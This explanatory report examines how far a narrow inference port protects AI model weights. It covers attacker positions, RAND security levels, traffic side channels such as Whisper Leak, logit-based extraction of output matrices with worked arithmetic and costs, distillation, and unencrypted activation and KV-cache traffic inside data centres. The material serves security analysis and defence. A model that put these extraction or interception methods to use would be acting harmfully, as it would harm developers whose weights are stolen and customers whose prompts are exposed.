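# Does serving a model only through a narrow inference port protect its weights?

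## What is a narrow inference port, and which attackers is it meant to stop?

A narrow inference port is a single restricted connection to a server that runs an AI model. It accepts prompts, returns answers, and offers no other function. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind give the public access to their most capable models in roughly this way: customers send text over the internet and get text back, while the model stays on machines that the developer owns or rents. They do this partly for commercial reasons and partly for security, because nobody can recall a copy of a model once it is out. How much protection the arrangement gives depends on what access an attacker has.

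### What there is to steal

A large language model consists mostly of numbers called weights. During training, software repeatedly adjusts them until the model predicts its training text well. The largest models have hundreds of billions to a few trillion weights, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Weights can take up terabytes on disk.

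Inference means running a trained model on an input. Software first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words (three English words make about four tokens). The tokens then pass through the model's layers, each of which combines them with its own share of the weights. The intermediate numbers each layer produces are called activations. They change with the prompt, while the weights are the same for every user. The server stores some activations, the "keys" and "values" of earlier tokens, in the KV cache so it doesn't have to recompute them. The last layer produces the logits, which are scores for each token that could come next. The software uses these scores to pick a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process, so a 500-token answer takes about 500 rounds.

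The weights are the part a thief wants most. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, points out that they cost far more to make than to use. Reported training costs were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, in addition to the data and research that went into both. Someone who steals the finished weights avoids all of that but still needs hardware, at a running cost that RAND put below half a cent per thousand tokens. The thief also needs the model's architecture (the order and layout of its calculations), but may be able to work it out from the weights.

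A thief who runs a private copy also escapes the developer's controls. Sella Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, explained why in an interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*. The developer can't monitor requests that no longer reach it, and further training can remove the refusals it trained into the model. Nevo also thinks it helps little that a better model will appear within months, because someone could still use the outdated copy to do something terrible. RAND counted one case, "arguably two", in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently, and cited press reports on models from Meta and Mistral.

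Weights are also easier to guard than most of a developer's secrets, because they are bulky and most people who use them never need to read them. An engineer, by contrast, can memorize an architecture and leave with it. RAND later found, in a study on protecting the ideas behind AI algorithms, that such ideas leak through conversations and visible screens, while a company can gather its weights on a few secured servers.

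### The path of one request

Suppose a customer asks a hosted model to summarise a contract. Details vary between companies, but the request goes roughly like this.

1. The customer's software encrypts the prompt with TLS, the protocol that also protects web browsing, and sends it over the internet. Someone listening on the way sees scrambled bytes, along with their quantity and timing.
2. The gateway, a machine at the edge of the developer's system, decrypts the prompt. It checks who is asking, applies usage limits and filters, and writes a log. The contract now sits in the gateway's memory as readable text. At Anthropic, according to Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025), an "API server" at this stage also turns the prompt into tokens.
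3. The gateway passes the request over the data centre's internal network to the inference server. Encryption on this leg is up to the operator. In the design that Anthropic sketched in 2025, the API server encrypts the request again before sending it on.
4. The inference server, which may be one machine or a group of them, hands the tokens to its accelerators, the specialised chips that do the arithmetic. The weights are already there, because the server loaded and decrypted them when it started. If several accelerators share a model, activations travel between them over fast links.
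5. The output tokens go back to the gateway, which may filter them, and from there under TLS to the customer.

Encrypting data in transit and in storage is routine, but encrypting it while in use is hard because the multiplications inside a model need the actual values of the prompt and the weights. Homomorphic encryption allows calculation on encrypted numbers, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged it too immature for inference at this scale. On an ordinary server, everything is therefore readable during computation. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* notes that prompts, weights and intermediate activations all pass through the accelerators' memory.

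Prompts and answers are therefore readable in at least two places, the gateway and the inference server. As Anthropic describes its own service, only the inference server ever receives the weights. An attacker who takes over the gateway gets a great deal of customer data, but still has to extract the weights from the inference server through the narrow port.

### One connection, one function

In its strict form, the port has five properties. The inference server accepts connections only from the gateway. Its only operation over that connection is to run the model on an input and return the output. It gives no access to files. It takes no management commands, so nobody can use the port to open a command line, change settings or install software. The server also opens no outbound connections, so a malicious program on it can't connect directly to its author.

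Operators enforce the network part of this through segmentation, which means dividing the network so that machines in one part can reach another only over listed connections. The rest depends on the software that handles requests at the port. The idea is current in industry. NVIDIA's reference design, in *Appendix C. Component Responsibilities and Interfaces*, specifies a "narrow HTTPS endpoint" that only approved callers can use, and RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* lists hardened interfaces, access controls and isolated environments among the essentials of deploying a model.

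The alternative is a server that staff can log in to, where anyone with permission to read the weight files can copy them with one command. In 2024 Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that hundreds of people had access to the weights even in the laboratories he thought most serious about security. He illustrated the risk with 50 employees, each of whom the chief executive trusts with 98 percent confidence not to steal. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all 50 stay honest is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36 percent, which leaves about a 64 percent chance of a theft. The independence assumption and the 98 percent figure are both crude, but the risk does grow with every person who can read the files. Nevo pointed out that the public also has access to the weights in a sense, but only through a very limited interface.

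Limiting a port to a single function does not protect the weights if that function reveals them. RAND gives the example of a program that returns one weight, chosen by its position in the list. The program never copies the model, but a thief who calls it often enough gets every weight. A program that lets an engineer run the model against any loss function (a formula that scores how wrong the output is) and returns the score has the same flaw, though it is harder to see. Protection depends on how much a caller can learn about the weights over many calls, which can be a lot even when the port offers few commands.

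Real systems also have functions at the port, or connections beside it, that the strict form lacks. The server has to load its weights, and in the reference design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the program that runs the model connects to a storage service for the encrypted weights and to a key service for what it needs to decrypt them. Operators need to replace software and check that the machine is still working. Commercial interfaces sometimes do more than answer prompts. RAND's description of a public service includes token likelihoods, which are derived from the logits, and fine-tuning, in which customers train the model further on their own data.

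### Five attacker positions

Whether the port helps depends on what the attacker can already reach. Five positions cover the cases that matter here.

| Position | Where the attacker stands | What is within reach from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | Outside, with a valid account | Own prompts and the answers to them |
| Outside interceptor | On the path between user and gateway | Encrypted traffic, its size and timing; perhaps the power to delay or alter it |
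| Inside interceptor | On the data centre's network, behind the gateway | Whatever travels there unencrypted: prompts, answers, in some set-ups activations |
| Server intruder | On the inference server, running code or reading memory | The server's memory, weights included, unless hardware protects it |
| Host controller | At the machine itself, or in control of the system beneath the server's software | The hardware, and on an ordinary machine all of its memory |

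Security engineers call both interceptors a man in the middle. TLS protects traffic on the outside path, while traffic on the inside path may or may not have similar protection. "Compromised server" will mean an inference server with a server intruder on it.

Many inference servers are virtual machines, which share a physical computer under the control of a lower layer of software called the hypervisor. The host controller is whoever runs this layer, which sits beneath the server's own defences. Cohere's *Security Model* states that when customers use a hosted model without special hardware protection, the company that supplies the infrastructure can read anything in the host's memory. A dishonest technician at that company could do the same, and so could a burglar with the right equipment.

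An attacker's position can change during an attack. An ordinary user who finds a bug in the software behind the port may become a server intruder within minutes, and an employee may start in any position in the table. The port is meant to stop people who are not yet on the server: the ordinary user, the inside interceptor who tries to send his own requests, the intruder on another machine in the company's network, and the employee who would otherwise have a login. It gives them no way to request the weight file. The server intruder and the host controller can already reach the weights, so the port matters to them mainly as a channel they could use to send the weights out.

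### RAND's security levels

The table describes access but not skill. A student and an intelligence service can both open an account. Most discussions of skill and resources use the scale that RAND introduced in 2024, which grades a system by the strongest kind of operation it can probably withstand.

- SL1: amateurs, including hobbyists and attackers who try every address on the internet without picking a target.
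- SL2: professionals who act opportunistically, with moderate effort or without a particular target.
- SL3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders. RAND also places terrorist organisations and industrial spies here.
- SL4: most standard operations of leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, of the kind that the top countries can mount more than a hundred times a year.
- SL5: most of the top-priority operations of the most capable states, of which there are only a handful.

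RAND compiled a benchmark for each level from the literature and interviews with 32 experts. Each benchmark lists the measures that RAND estimates to be the minimum for that level, and is meant for calibration, not as a standard for certification. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about details of SL3. They were more divided about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system would seriously hinder the most capable states. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) and RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) both build on the scale. The newsletter *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading developers at roughly SL3.

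### What SL3 asks of the interface

RAND's benchmark introduces the narrow port at SL3, under the heading "Permitted Interfaces". The basic rule is that even authorised people may work with the weights only through software that makes copying them difficult, and nobody gets direct read access to any copy. The rule covers every interface to every copy, so a research server with readable weight files breaks it even if the public service is well guarded.

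RAND accepts three ways of meeting it. The first is to allow only functions that the security team has reviewed and found hard to abuse. For serving customers, these functions take only text as input and return only the chosen tokens or the logits. This is almost exactly the narrow port, though a full set of logits reveals far more than the chosen token because it includes a score for every possible next token. Trusted researchers can have two further functions for training, one that runs the model forwards on numerical inputs and one that runs error signals backwards through it. The second way is to let approved staff run any code they like behind a strict cap on total output. The third is to let them work freely in an isolated room that no data can leave.

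Code that handles the weights should also offer only simple forms of access, expose as little as possible to attack, and use a minimum of outside code, all of it well established. RAND follows the security researcher Mark Dowd in reasoning that a persistent attacker will eventually find a bug in whatever is exposed, so the exposure itself is the weakness. Neither favoured customers nor staff should have a separate interface that bypasses the monitoring. Several people, including a senior executive, must approve the making of any full copy of the weights, such as one for a new data centre.

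RAND also limits how many people can have each kind of access. Anyone may use inference, but at most 100 people may run their own code behind the output cap, 50 may enter the isolated room and 20 may make copies. These limits are strict compared with the hundreds of people Nevo described as having access that same year, and the experts disagreed about them more than about most topics. Some insisted that weights can be secure only if no more than a few dozen people have access to them, while others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. RAND concedes that much of the software researchers use to debug and study models gives full access to the weights and would fail all three tests.

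Even at SL3, the interface is not meant to be the only defence. The benchmark assumes attackers who know of unreported software flaws or already have a foothold inside, so it calls for two independent layers of defence, each of which should hold if the other fails completely. SL4 calls for four layers and moves the interface into specialised hardware, and SL5 adds far stricter isolation.

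## What can an attacker learn from the traffic that passes through the port?

An ordinary user is a greater danger to the weights than an outsider who tries to read or change other people's prompts and answers. The user sees only his own traffic, but he can choose his prompts freely and send millions of them, and the answers to well-chosen prompts can carry information about the weights.

### Where the encryption ends

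TLS encrypts the content of a connection and detects any changes made in transit. It also lets the customer's software use a certificate to check that it has reached the right server. If the owner of a café's wireless network alters a customer's messages to a model, the receiving software detects the change and closes the connection. If the owner poses as the developer, the check fails because he has no valid certificate.

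All of this applies to one connection between two machines, and the machine at the far end may not belong to the developer. Many employers route their staff's web traffic through an inspection proxy, which decrypts it, scans it and encrypts it again. The staff's computers accept this because the employer has installed its own certificate on them. Many online services sit behind a content delivery network, a company whose servers accept the customer's connection and forward the request over a second one. Other customers buy access through a reseller that passes prompts on to several developers. TLS "terminates" at each of these points, meaning that the prompt is readable there, as it is at the developer's own gateway. An attacker who controls one of these machines can therefore read the prompt without breaking any encryption.

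From there the attacker can read every prompt and answer. He can also rewrite them, which is most dangerous when the customer's software runs code the model has written, because it would also run any line he inserted. And he can copy the customer's API key, a secret string the software sends with each request so the developer knows whose account to charge. He can then send requests from his own computer until somebody cancels the key.

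Some customers make their own connections less secure. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) recovered hidden reasoning, the working text that a model generates before its answer and that developers often withhold, from sessions that users had published online. In one session with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, the user had supplied an access token and the address of a proxy on a local network. The address began with "http", so the connection to the proxy did not use TLS. In a session with Claude Haiku 4.5, the hidden reasoning contained the user's full API key and a reminder to leave it out of the answer.

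None of this brings the attacker closer to the weights, which stay inside the developer's network. The link to the customer carries only text, so he can't record a weight file however long he listens. A stolen key only lets him act as an ordinary user on somebody else's account, with whatever functions that account has.

### What encrypted traffic still shows

TLS hides the text of a message but not its length. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) explains that, with the ciphers in common use, an encrypted message is as long as the original plus a small constant. This matters mainly because most services stream their answers, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as the model has produced it so that the customer can start reading. The interceptor therefore sees a long series of small messages, each with a size and an arrival time.

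Suppose each message is 100 bytes longer than the token it carries, and an attacker sees messages of 103, 105 and 102 bytes. He then knows the answer begins with tokens of three, five and two characters. Weiss and colleagues showed in 2024 that a second language model can turn a series of such lengths into a plausible reconstruction of the answer. In response, the content delivery network Cloudflare began adding a string of random length to each token it streamed.

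Timing leaks information too. McDonald and Bar Or describe an attack by Carlini and Nasr on speculative decoding, which generates easy tokens faster than hard ones, and another by Zhang and colleagues, who estimated the number of tokens from the total response time. The number of tokens in a translation can reveal which language the customer asked for. Even an ordinary user can carry out one timing attack. Some services keep the results of recent prompts in a shared cache and answer faster when a new prompt begins the same way, so Zheng and colleagues could send probe prompts and infer from quick replies what other customers had written.

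McDonald and Bar Or, of Microsoft, tested whether an eavesdropper could recognise the topic of a conversation. They chose the legality of money laundering and had a language model write 100 versions of the question. They sent each version 100 times to each of 28 commercial models, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They added stray spaces to make every prompt slightly different, so that caching wouldn't distort the timing. They recorded only the sizes and arrival times of the encrypted messages, and trained three kinds of classifier to pick out the money-laundering questions. They kept a fifth of the phrasings out of the training data and used them for the test.

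McDonald and Bar Or scored the classifiers by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high only when a classifier finds most of the target conversations and raises few false alarms. Guessing would score about 50 percent. The best classifier scored above 97 percent for 17 of the 28 models, including several from OpenAI, Mistral, xAI and DeepSeek. McDonald and Bar Or write that 17 models passed 98 percent, but only 12 or 13 of the scores they list reach it. Scores were 82 to 84 percent for Google's Gemini models and 71 to 78 percent for Amazon's Nova models.

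Those scores come from a test in which nearly half the conversations were about money laundering. Such questions would be very rare for a government watching a whole network, so McDonald and Bar Or projected their results to one target among 10,000 other conversations. They estimate that for 17 models, an eavesdropper willing to catch only 5 to 20 percent of the targets would have no false alarms. This estimate rests on little data. The published figures are consistent with a test set of about 2,300 background conversations in which these classifiers happened to raise no false alarms. A single false alarm would have cut the projected share of correct alarms from 100 percent to about 1 percent at the most cautious setting. McDonald and Bar Or themselves advise a conservative reading. However, they also found that the attack improved with more training data, and they did not test conversations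 of several turns, which probably leak more.

McDonald and Bar Or told the providers about the attack in June 2025 and published in November. OpenAI and xAI shipped fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October, while other providers declined or never replied. OpenAI and Microsoft now add a random amount of extra text to each streamed piece, much as Cloudflare does. On Microsoft's version of GPT-4o mini, this lowered one classifier's median score over five trials from 97.5 to 92.9 percent. McDonald and Bar Or think this probably removes the practical risk from present techniques, but 92.9 percent is still far better than guessing. Sending tokens in groups of five lowered the score on OpenAI's own GPT-4o mini from 98.2 to 94.8 percent and helped most other models more. Mixing in dummy messages brought it to 93.3 percent but required two to three times the traffic. Sending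 messages of uniform size at a constant rate would protect better, but it wastes bandwidth and slows the answer down.

For customers, these leaks can be serious. A dissident or a patient may be at risk from the topic alone. The leaks say nothing about the weights, however, because sizes and timings depend mainly on the text and the load on the server. (A compromised server could vary its timing on purpose to send data out, but the interceptor considered here has no accomplice inside.)

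### Why logits reveal part of the weights

If the port returns logits along with the text, an ordinary user can calculate some of the weights from them without intercepting any traffic, because the last step of a language model is a matrix multiplication.

By that step, the model has condensed the text so far into a list of *d* numbers, called the hidden vector, *h*. Engineers call *d* the model's width. The model multiplies *h* by a fixed table of weights, the output matrix *W*, which has one row of *d* numbers for each token in the vocabulary. Each token's logit is the sum of the products of its row with *h*, or, for all tokens at once:

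logits = *W* × *h*

A model's vocabulary is much larger than its width. GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens, and a typical width is a few thousand. The server therefore computes about 100,000 logits from a few thousand numbers, so the logits can't all vary independently.

A toy model with four tokens and a width of 2 shows the consequence.

| Token | Its row in *W* (secret) | Logit for prompt A, *h* = (1, 2) | Logit for prompt B, *h* = (3, 1) | Logit for prompt C, *h* = (5, 5) |
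|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| dog | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| fish | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| bird | (2, −1) | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The user sees the logits but not the secret rows or the hidden vectors. He notices that column C is twice column A plus column B, for every token. The logits for any further prompt will also be a mixture of columns A and B. The rank of the table is the largest number of columns that can be chosen so that none is a mixture of the others. Here the rank is 2, so he has learned that the model's width is 2.

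Real logits contain rounding errors, so no column is an exact mixture of the others. Attackers therefore use the singular value decomposition, a standard procedure that splits a table of numbers into independent directions. Each direction gets a singular value, which measures how much of the data lies along it. In the example, the singular values are about 15.1, 3.3 and 0. With real logits, the zeros become very small numbers, so the attacker looks for a sudden drop in the values.

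He can also recover the matrix, though not its exact entries. Suppose he takes columns A and B as his estimate. His rows are then (1, 3) for "cat", (2, 1) for "dog", (3, 4) for "fish" and (0, 5) for "bird". These aren't the true rows, but "fish" is still the sum of "cat" and "dog", and "bird" is still twice "cat" minus "dog", as in the true matrix. In general, his estimate equals *W* × *G*, where *G* is an unknown *d*-by-*d* matrix. Mathematicians therefore say that the attack recovers the matrix "up to a linear transformation". The decomposition gives the same kind of estimate, with less rounding error because it uses all the columns. More prompts won't determine *G* by this method, since a model with the output matrix *W* × *G* and correspondingly altered hidden vectors would return exactly the same logits.

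### The attacks on OpenAI's models in 2024

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues) and *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta) independently reported this weakness in March 2024. The method worked almost perfectly on open models, whose weights anyone can check. Carlini and colleagues correctly measured the width of Meta's LLaMA 65B as 8,192, give or take 2. For the small model GPT-2, they measured 757 instead of the documented 768, then found that the model actually uses only 757 dimensions.

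Commercial services posed a further obstacle, because none returned the full list of logits. OpenAI's returned log-probabilities for the five likeliest tokens. A log-probability is the logit minus a term that is the same for every token and makes the probabilities add up to one. But the interface also accepted a "logit bias", a number that customers could add to the logits of chosen tokens, for instance to ban a word. The two functions together were enough. The attacker adds a large bias *B* to four tokens, which pushes them into the top five beside the token that would normally have won. He then subtracts log-probabilities, and the common term cancels:

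gap between the winner's logit and the token's logit = winner's log-probability − token's log-probability + *B*

If *B* is 50 and the interface returns −45 for the winner and −1 for the token, the token's true logit is 6 below the winner's. Finlayson and colleagues calculated that getting one complete list of logits for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes 25,000 such calls, and that the attacker needs a number of lists equal to the model's width. They still estimated a cost of only $512 for a model like GPT-3.5 Turbo, because each call can be tiny. That figure assumes the interface gives the same answer every time. OpenAI's didn't, and their method for handling the variation raised the estimate to $2,724.

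With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues attacked five of its models.

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the output matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

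OpenAI confirmed all five widths. For ada and babbage, the researchers extracted the whole output matrix, which closely matched the real one after they aligned the two with a linear transformation. They did not extract the other three matrices, to keep those weights secure, and they later deleted the data. Finlayson and colleagues published their estimate of GPT-3.5 Turbo's width. They collected nearly 6,000 lists of logits from the model and saw the singular values drop between positions 4,600 and 4,650. Faulty outputs can only raise the position of the drop, and widths are often powers of two, so they guessed 4,096. Most known models of that width have around 7 billion weights.

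This attack stole real weights through a public interface, but only a small share of them. In a model with the dimensions of Meta's Llama 3 70B (70 billion weights, a width of 8,192 and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens), the output matrix holds about 1.05 billion weights, or 1.5 percent of the total. An attacker can't run the model with that layer alone, and Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for the matrix. They presented the attack as proof that a deployed model can leak precise weights at all.

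### What the interfaces return now

Both groups considered which functions a developer could remove. Hiding the log-probabilities isn't enough while the logit bias remains, because an attacker can raise a token's bias step by step until the model outputs that token. The bias needed equals the gap between that token's logit and the top token's. Carlini and colleagues' best version of this method took 3.7 queries per logit. Finlayson and colleagues showed that an attacker who has collected enough complete lists of logits needs only *d* logits from each new prompt to calculate the rest, and can publish the lists for others to reuse. They concluded that removing the logit bias does stop the attack, but customers who use it to control the output would lose that option. A milder measure is to forbid using the logit bias and log-probabilities in the same request, which made the attack about ten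 times as expensive.

Google and OpenAI both changed their interfaces after Carlini and colleagues had warned them. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) reports that by October 2025 OpenAI was the only major commercial provider that still gave access to log-probabilities, and only for a handful of models. Interfaces that return probabilities typically limit them to 20 tokens per step (*Beyond Indistinguishability*, 2026). Even this limited output can reveal more than a developer intends. *What do your logits know?* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the top 20 logits and could predict, better than chance, properties of the input that the question hadn't asked about. The classifiers recovered information about the prompt, though, not about the weights.

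RAND's SL3 benchmark permits both chosen tokens and logits, but logits reveal much more about the output matrix. A port that returns only text and accepts no logit bias doesn't provide the numbers that the 2024 attack needs. A user could still estimate some token probabilities by repeating one prompt thousands of times and counting how often each token appears, but most of the vocabulary would never appear. Carlini and colleagues also warned that other settings could leak logits, such as an unrestricted "temperature", which controls how randomly the software picks tokens, so a strict port fixes or limits those settings too.

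### Attempts to go beyond the output matrix

The layers before the output matrix are harder to extract because they aren't plain multiplications. Researchers had extracted complete small networks before 2024, but Carlini and colleagues give several reasons why those methods fail on a production language model. The methods work by changing the input very slightly and observing the output, but a language model accepts only whole tokens. They also depend on a simpler kind of network, and they don't work with the size of commercial models or the limited precision of their outputs. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extract more than a single layer.

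Some later work tries to finish stealing that layer. Most models rescale the hidden vector to a standard length just before the output matrix, so all hidden vectors lie on a sphere. The matrix stretches the sphere into a many-dimensional ellipse, and the shape of the ellipse shows how the matrix stretches, which determines about half of the unknown numbers in *G*. Finlayson and colleagues recovered the ellipse in 2025 for a model with one million weights and a width of 64. Larger models require far more queries, about 8.4 million complete outputs for a width of 4,096. At OpenAI's prices of September 2025, the queries would cost around $150,000 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and more than $16 million for a model with 70 billion weights priced like GPT-4 Turbo. Computing time grows with the sixth power of the width, so doubling the width multiplies it by 64. Extrapolating from widths of up to 256, they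 estimated that the calculation would take thousands of years for the 70-billion-weight model. They call the extrapolation rough, and a better algorithm could overturn it, but the attacker would still have only the last layer.

*Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues, 2026) shows that queries can, in principle, recover the exact weights of a model with a single attention head. Attention is the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token counts in a language model. If the input has only one position, that position gets all the attention, and an attacker can read one set of weights directly from the answers. With two positions, the attention formula reduces to a simple curve, and inverting it turns each answer into a linear equation in the remaining weights. For a model of width 100, the first step takes 100 queries and the second takes 10,000.

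The result reverses for language models, which have many heads in every layer. Bhattamishra and colleagues proved that different weights can then produce exactly the same answers to every possible input, so no number of queries can reveal which set the developer has. This is weaker protection than it sounds, because any set that behaves identically would be just as useful to a thief, but he would still have to find one. The procedure for single heads also assumes that the attacker can feed in arbitrary lists of numbers and read a precise numerical result, and a text port allows neither.

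The same assumption limits the furthest-reaching attack. *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (Hasan and Vassilev, 2026) targets the feed-forward networks, which hold a large share of a transformer's weights. The researchers fed such a network slightly different inputs and measured how its output curved, because each unit bends the output along its own direction, which comes from the unit's weights. On small image classifiers, 8,193 queries recovered these directions with an average alignment above 0.91, where 1 is a perfect match. The researchers then used further queries to fit the remaining weights. When they replaced the original network with the copy, the classifier gave the same answer for more than 92 percent of images. Rounding the outputs or adding noise hindered the attack only until the researchers adjusted how much they varied the inputs.

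But Hasan and Vassilev queried the network directly, in the middle of the model. They state that this differs from querying an interface that returns labels or final logits, and that such access might arise when a service splits a model into parts that other machines can call separately. The number of queries also grows with the square of the width. Their networks had a width of 64, and the same procedure at a width of 8,192 would take about 134 million queries for a single set of measurements. The later work strengthens the case for keeping every internal interface closed, but none of it recovers weights deeper than the last layer of a commercial language model from outside.

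### Copying the behaviour instead

A user who can't get the weights may settle for a model that gives similar answers. In distillation, the user sends many prompts to the original model, stores the answers, and trains another model to reproduce them. The copy has its own weights and often a different size and architecture. *JudgeStealer* (2026) distinguishes this extraction of a model's functions from the extraction of its components. As an example of extracting functions, it cites Birch and colleagues, who distilled ChatGPT-3.5 Turbo's behaviour on a particular task into a smaller model on their own hardware. Other researchers have distilled the ability to write code.

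Distillation costs the attacker more than stealing the weights would, because he has to pay for the answers and the training and needs a capable model to start from. Models distilled through queries alone also typically fall well short of the original, according to *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026). Someone who steals the weights gets all the original's abilities, including those he never thought to ask about. But a narrow copy may be good enough for an attacker who wants only one skill. Carlini and colleagues left open whether extracting weights through an interface adds much to the danger that distillation already poses.

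Restricting the port's functions does little to prevent distillation. A distiller uses the port as intended, sending prompts and reading answers, and differs from a legitimate customer only in the volume and pattern of requests. Removing logits slows distillation, because the copy learns more from a full list of probabilities than from a single chosen token. Otherwise, the developer has to rely on the gateway, which can limit each account's usage and look for suspicious patterns. Distillers can respond by spreading their requests over many accounts. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) aims to counter this tactic.

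## What do unencrypted activations inside the data centre give away?

A request to a large model creates far more traffic behind the gateway than the customer sees. Much of it is activations, which serving software usually sends unencrypted. Someone who intercepts this traffic inside the data centre can get customers' prompts from it in several ways. Working out the weights from activations is much harder, but the weights also cross the network whenever a server loads them.

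### Why a model generates internal traffic

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured 183 gigabytes of usable memory on an NVIDIA B200 accelerator. A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes per weight takes up 140 gigabytes, so it just fits on one. A model with a trillion weights needs at least six accelerators even at one byte per weight, and more in practice because the KV cache also takes up memory.

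Operators can divide a model by layers (pipeline parallelism), so that one accelerator computes the first layers and passes the activations to the next. For a model of width 8,192, each handover transfers about 16 kilobytes per token. In tensor parallelism, operators split the matrices themselves, so each accelerator computes part of every result, and the accelerators must combine these parts several times per token. Many recent models also contain sub-networks called experts, and each token uses only a few of them. If the experts are on different servers, those servers exchange data for every token they generate, according to *Remote Direct Memory Access (RDMA) and Networking Configuration*, part of the documentation for llm-d, a system for running models on many machines.

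Large services may also use one server to read the prompt and compute its KV cache (the "prefill") and another to write the answer (the "decode"). The first server has to send the cache to the second before the first token can appear. For a model with the dimensions of Llama 3 70B, the cache takes about 0.33 megabytes per token, so a prompt of 10,000 tokens, or about 45 kilobytes of text, produces 3.3 gigabytes of keys and values.

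Ordinary network connections are too slow for that. Operators use remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which the network card copies data from one machine's memory to another's without involving the operating system. In NVIDIA's *Disaggregated Inference Communication Guide*, the first token took about 98 seconds to appear over an ordinary TCP connection and 0.2 to 0.5 seconds with RDMA.

### What crosses each link

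Four kinds of link carry the traffic.

| Link | What crosses it | Encrypted by default in 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Storage to server | The weight files | Yes for downloads over HTTPS; no over plain RDMA |
| Server to server | Activations, KV cache, tokens | Usually not |
| Accelerator to accelerator | Activations and partial results | Not outside confidential computing |
| Processor to accelerator | Weights at start-up, then tokens in and out | Not outside confidential computing |

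The last two links run inside a server or a rack. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives NVIDIA's NVLink as the example of a connection between accelerators in one rack. To listen on these links, an attacker needs physical access or control of the system beneath the server's software. Either makes him a host controller, who can already read all the memory on an ordinary machine. Encrypting the links therefore helps mainly if something also protects the memory.

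The links between servers are more exposed, because they run through switches and cables that many machines share. *MACsec-Protected RDMA on DPUs* (Inavolu and Hasan, 2026) shows the KV cache crossing such a network unencrypted, where a passive tap, a rogue switch or another customer of the same data centre could read it. The usual encryption, TLS or IPsec, doesn't help because it normally runs in the operating system or the application, and RDMA bypasses both.

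vLLM is a widely used open-source program for running language models. Its *Security* documentation calls all communication between its servers insecure by default, including KV cache transfers and the traffic of tensor and pipeline parallelism. PyTorch, the library vLLM uses to send these messages, doesn't encrypt them and accepts connections from anywhere without checks. The documentation tells operators to put the servers on an isolated network. Operators who also need encryption have to add it outside vLLM, for instance with IPsec or a helper program that wraps the connections in TLS.

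NVIDIA's Dynamo, which coordinates inference across many servers, has more encryption built in, but much of it is optional. NVIDIA's *Secure Deployment Guidelines* explain how to turn on TLS for the channel that carries requests, and how to make both ends prove their identity. For the RDMA network, they only advise keeping it inside the trusted zone. Another channel reports which pieces of text each server has cached, so that a follow-up question can go to a server that has already processed the conversation. When this channel runs on the messaging library ZMQ, Dynamo adds no authentication or encryption.

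Both projects rely on network segmentation, which somebody has to set up. The component that manages Dynamo on Kubernetes, a common system for running clusters, ships without rules restricting which machines may connect. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-567*, an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes a flaw in the vLLM service that transfers the KV cache. The developers meant the service to be reachable only at a private address, but PyTorch listened on every network connection the machine had, whatever address the operator specified. Anyone who could reach the service could send it crafted data and take control of the server.

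### Weights on their way to the accelerators

If a loading link is unencrypted, an attacker who intercepts it only has to record the complete weight file as it passes. At 400 gigabits per second, a common speed for such networks, the 140 gigabytes of a 70-billion-weight model take about three seconds to transfer, and a terabyte takes twenty. An attacker who attached his own recorder to a cable can carry the recording away, but one listening from a hijacked machine inside the data centre still has to get it out.

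Servers load weights when they start, when they replace a failed machine and when the developer releases a new version, so an interceptor may not have to wait long. Whether the interceptor can read them depends largely on where the files come from. vLLM downloads models over HTTPS, which protects them in transit. But operators who serve their own models often keep the files on a fast internal storage network, and Inavolu and Hasan list checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) among the data that moves by RDMA.

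Weights can also cross the network while a server is running. vLLM lets a training system update a live server's weights for reinforcement learning. If the training system runs on another machine, each update may send a full copy over the network.

The simplest protection is to encrypt the file before it leaves storage and give only the inference server the key, as in the reference design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic. A recording of the loading link is then useless without the key, even if the link itself is unencrypted.

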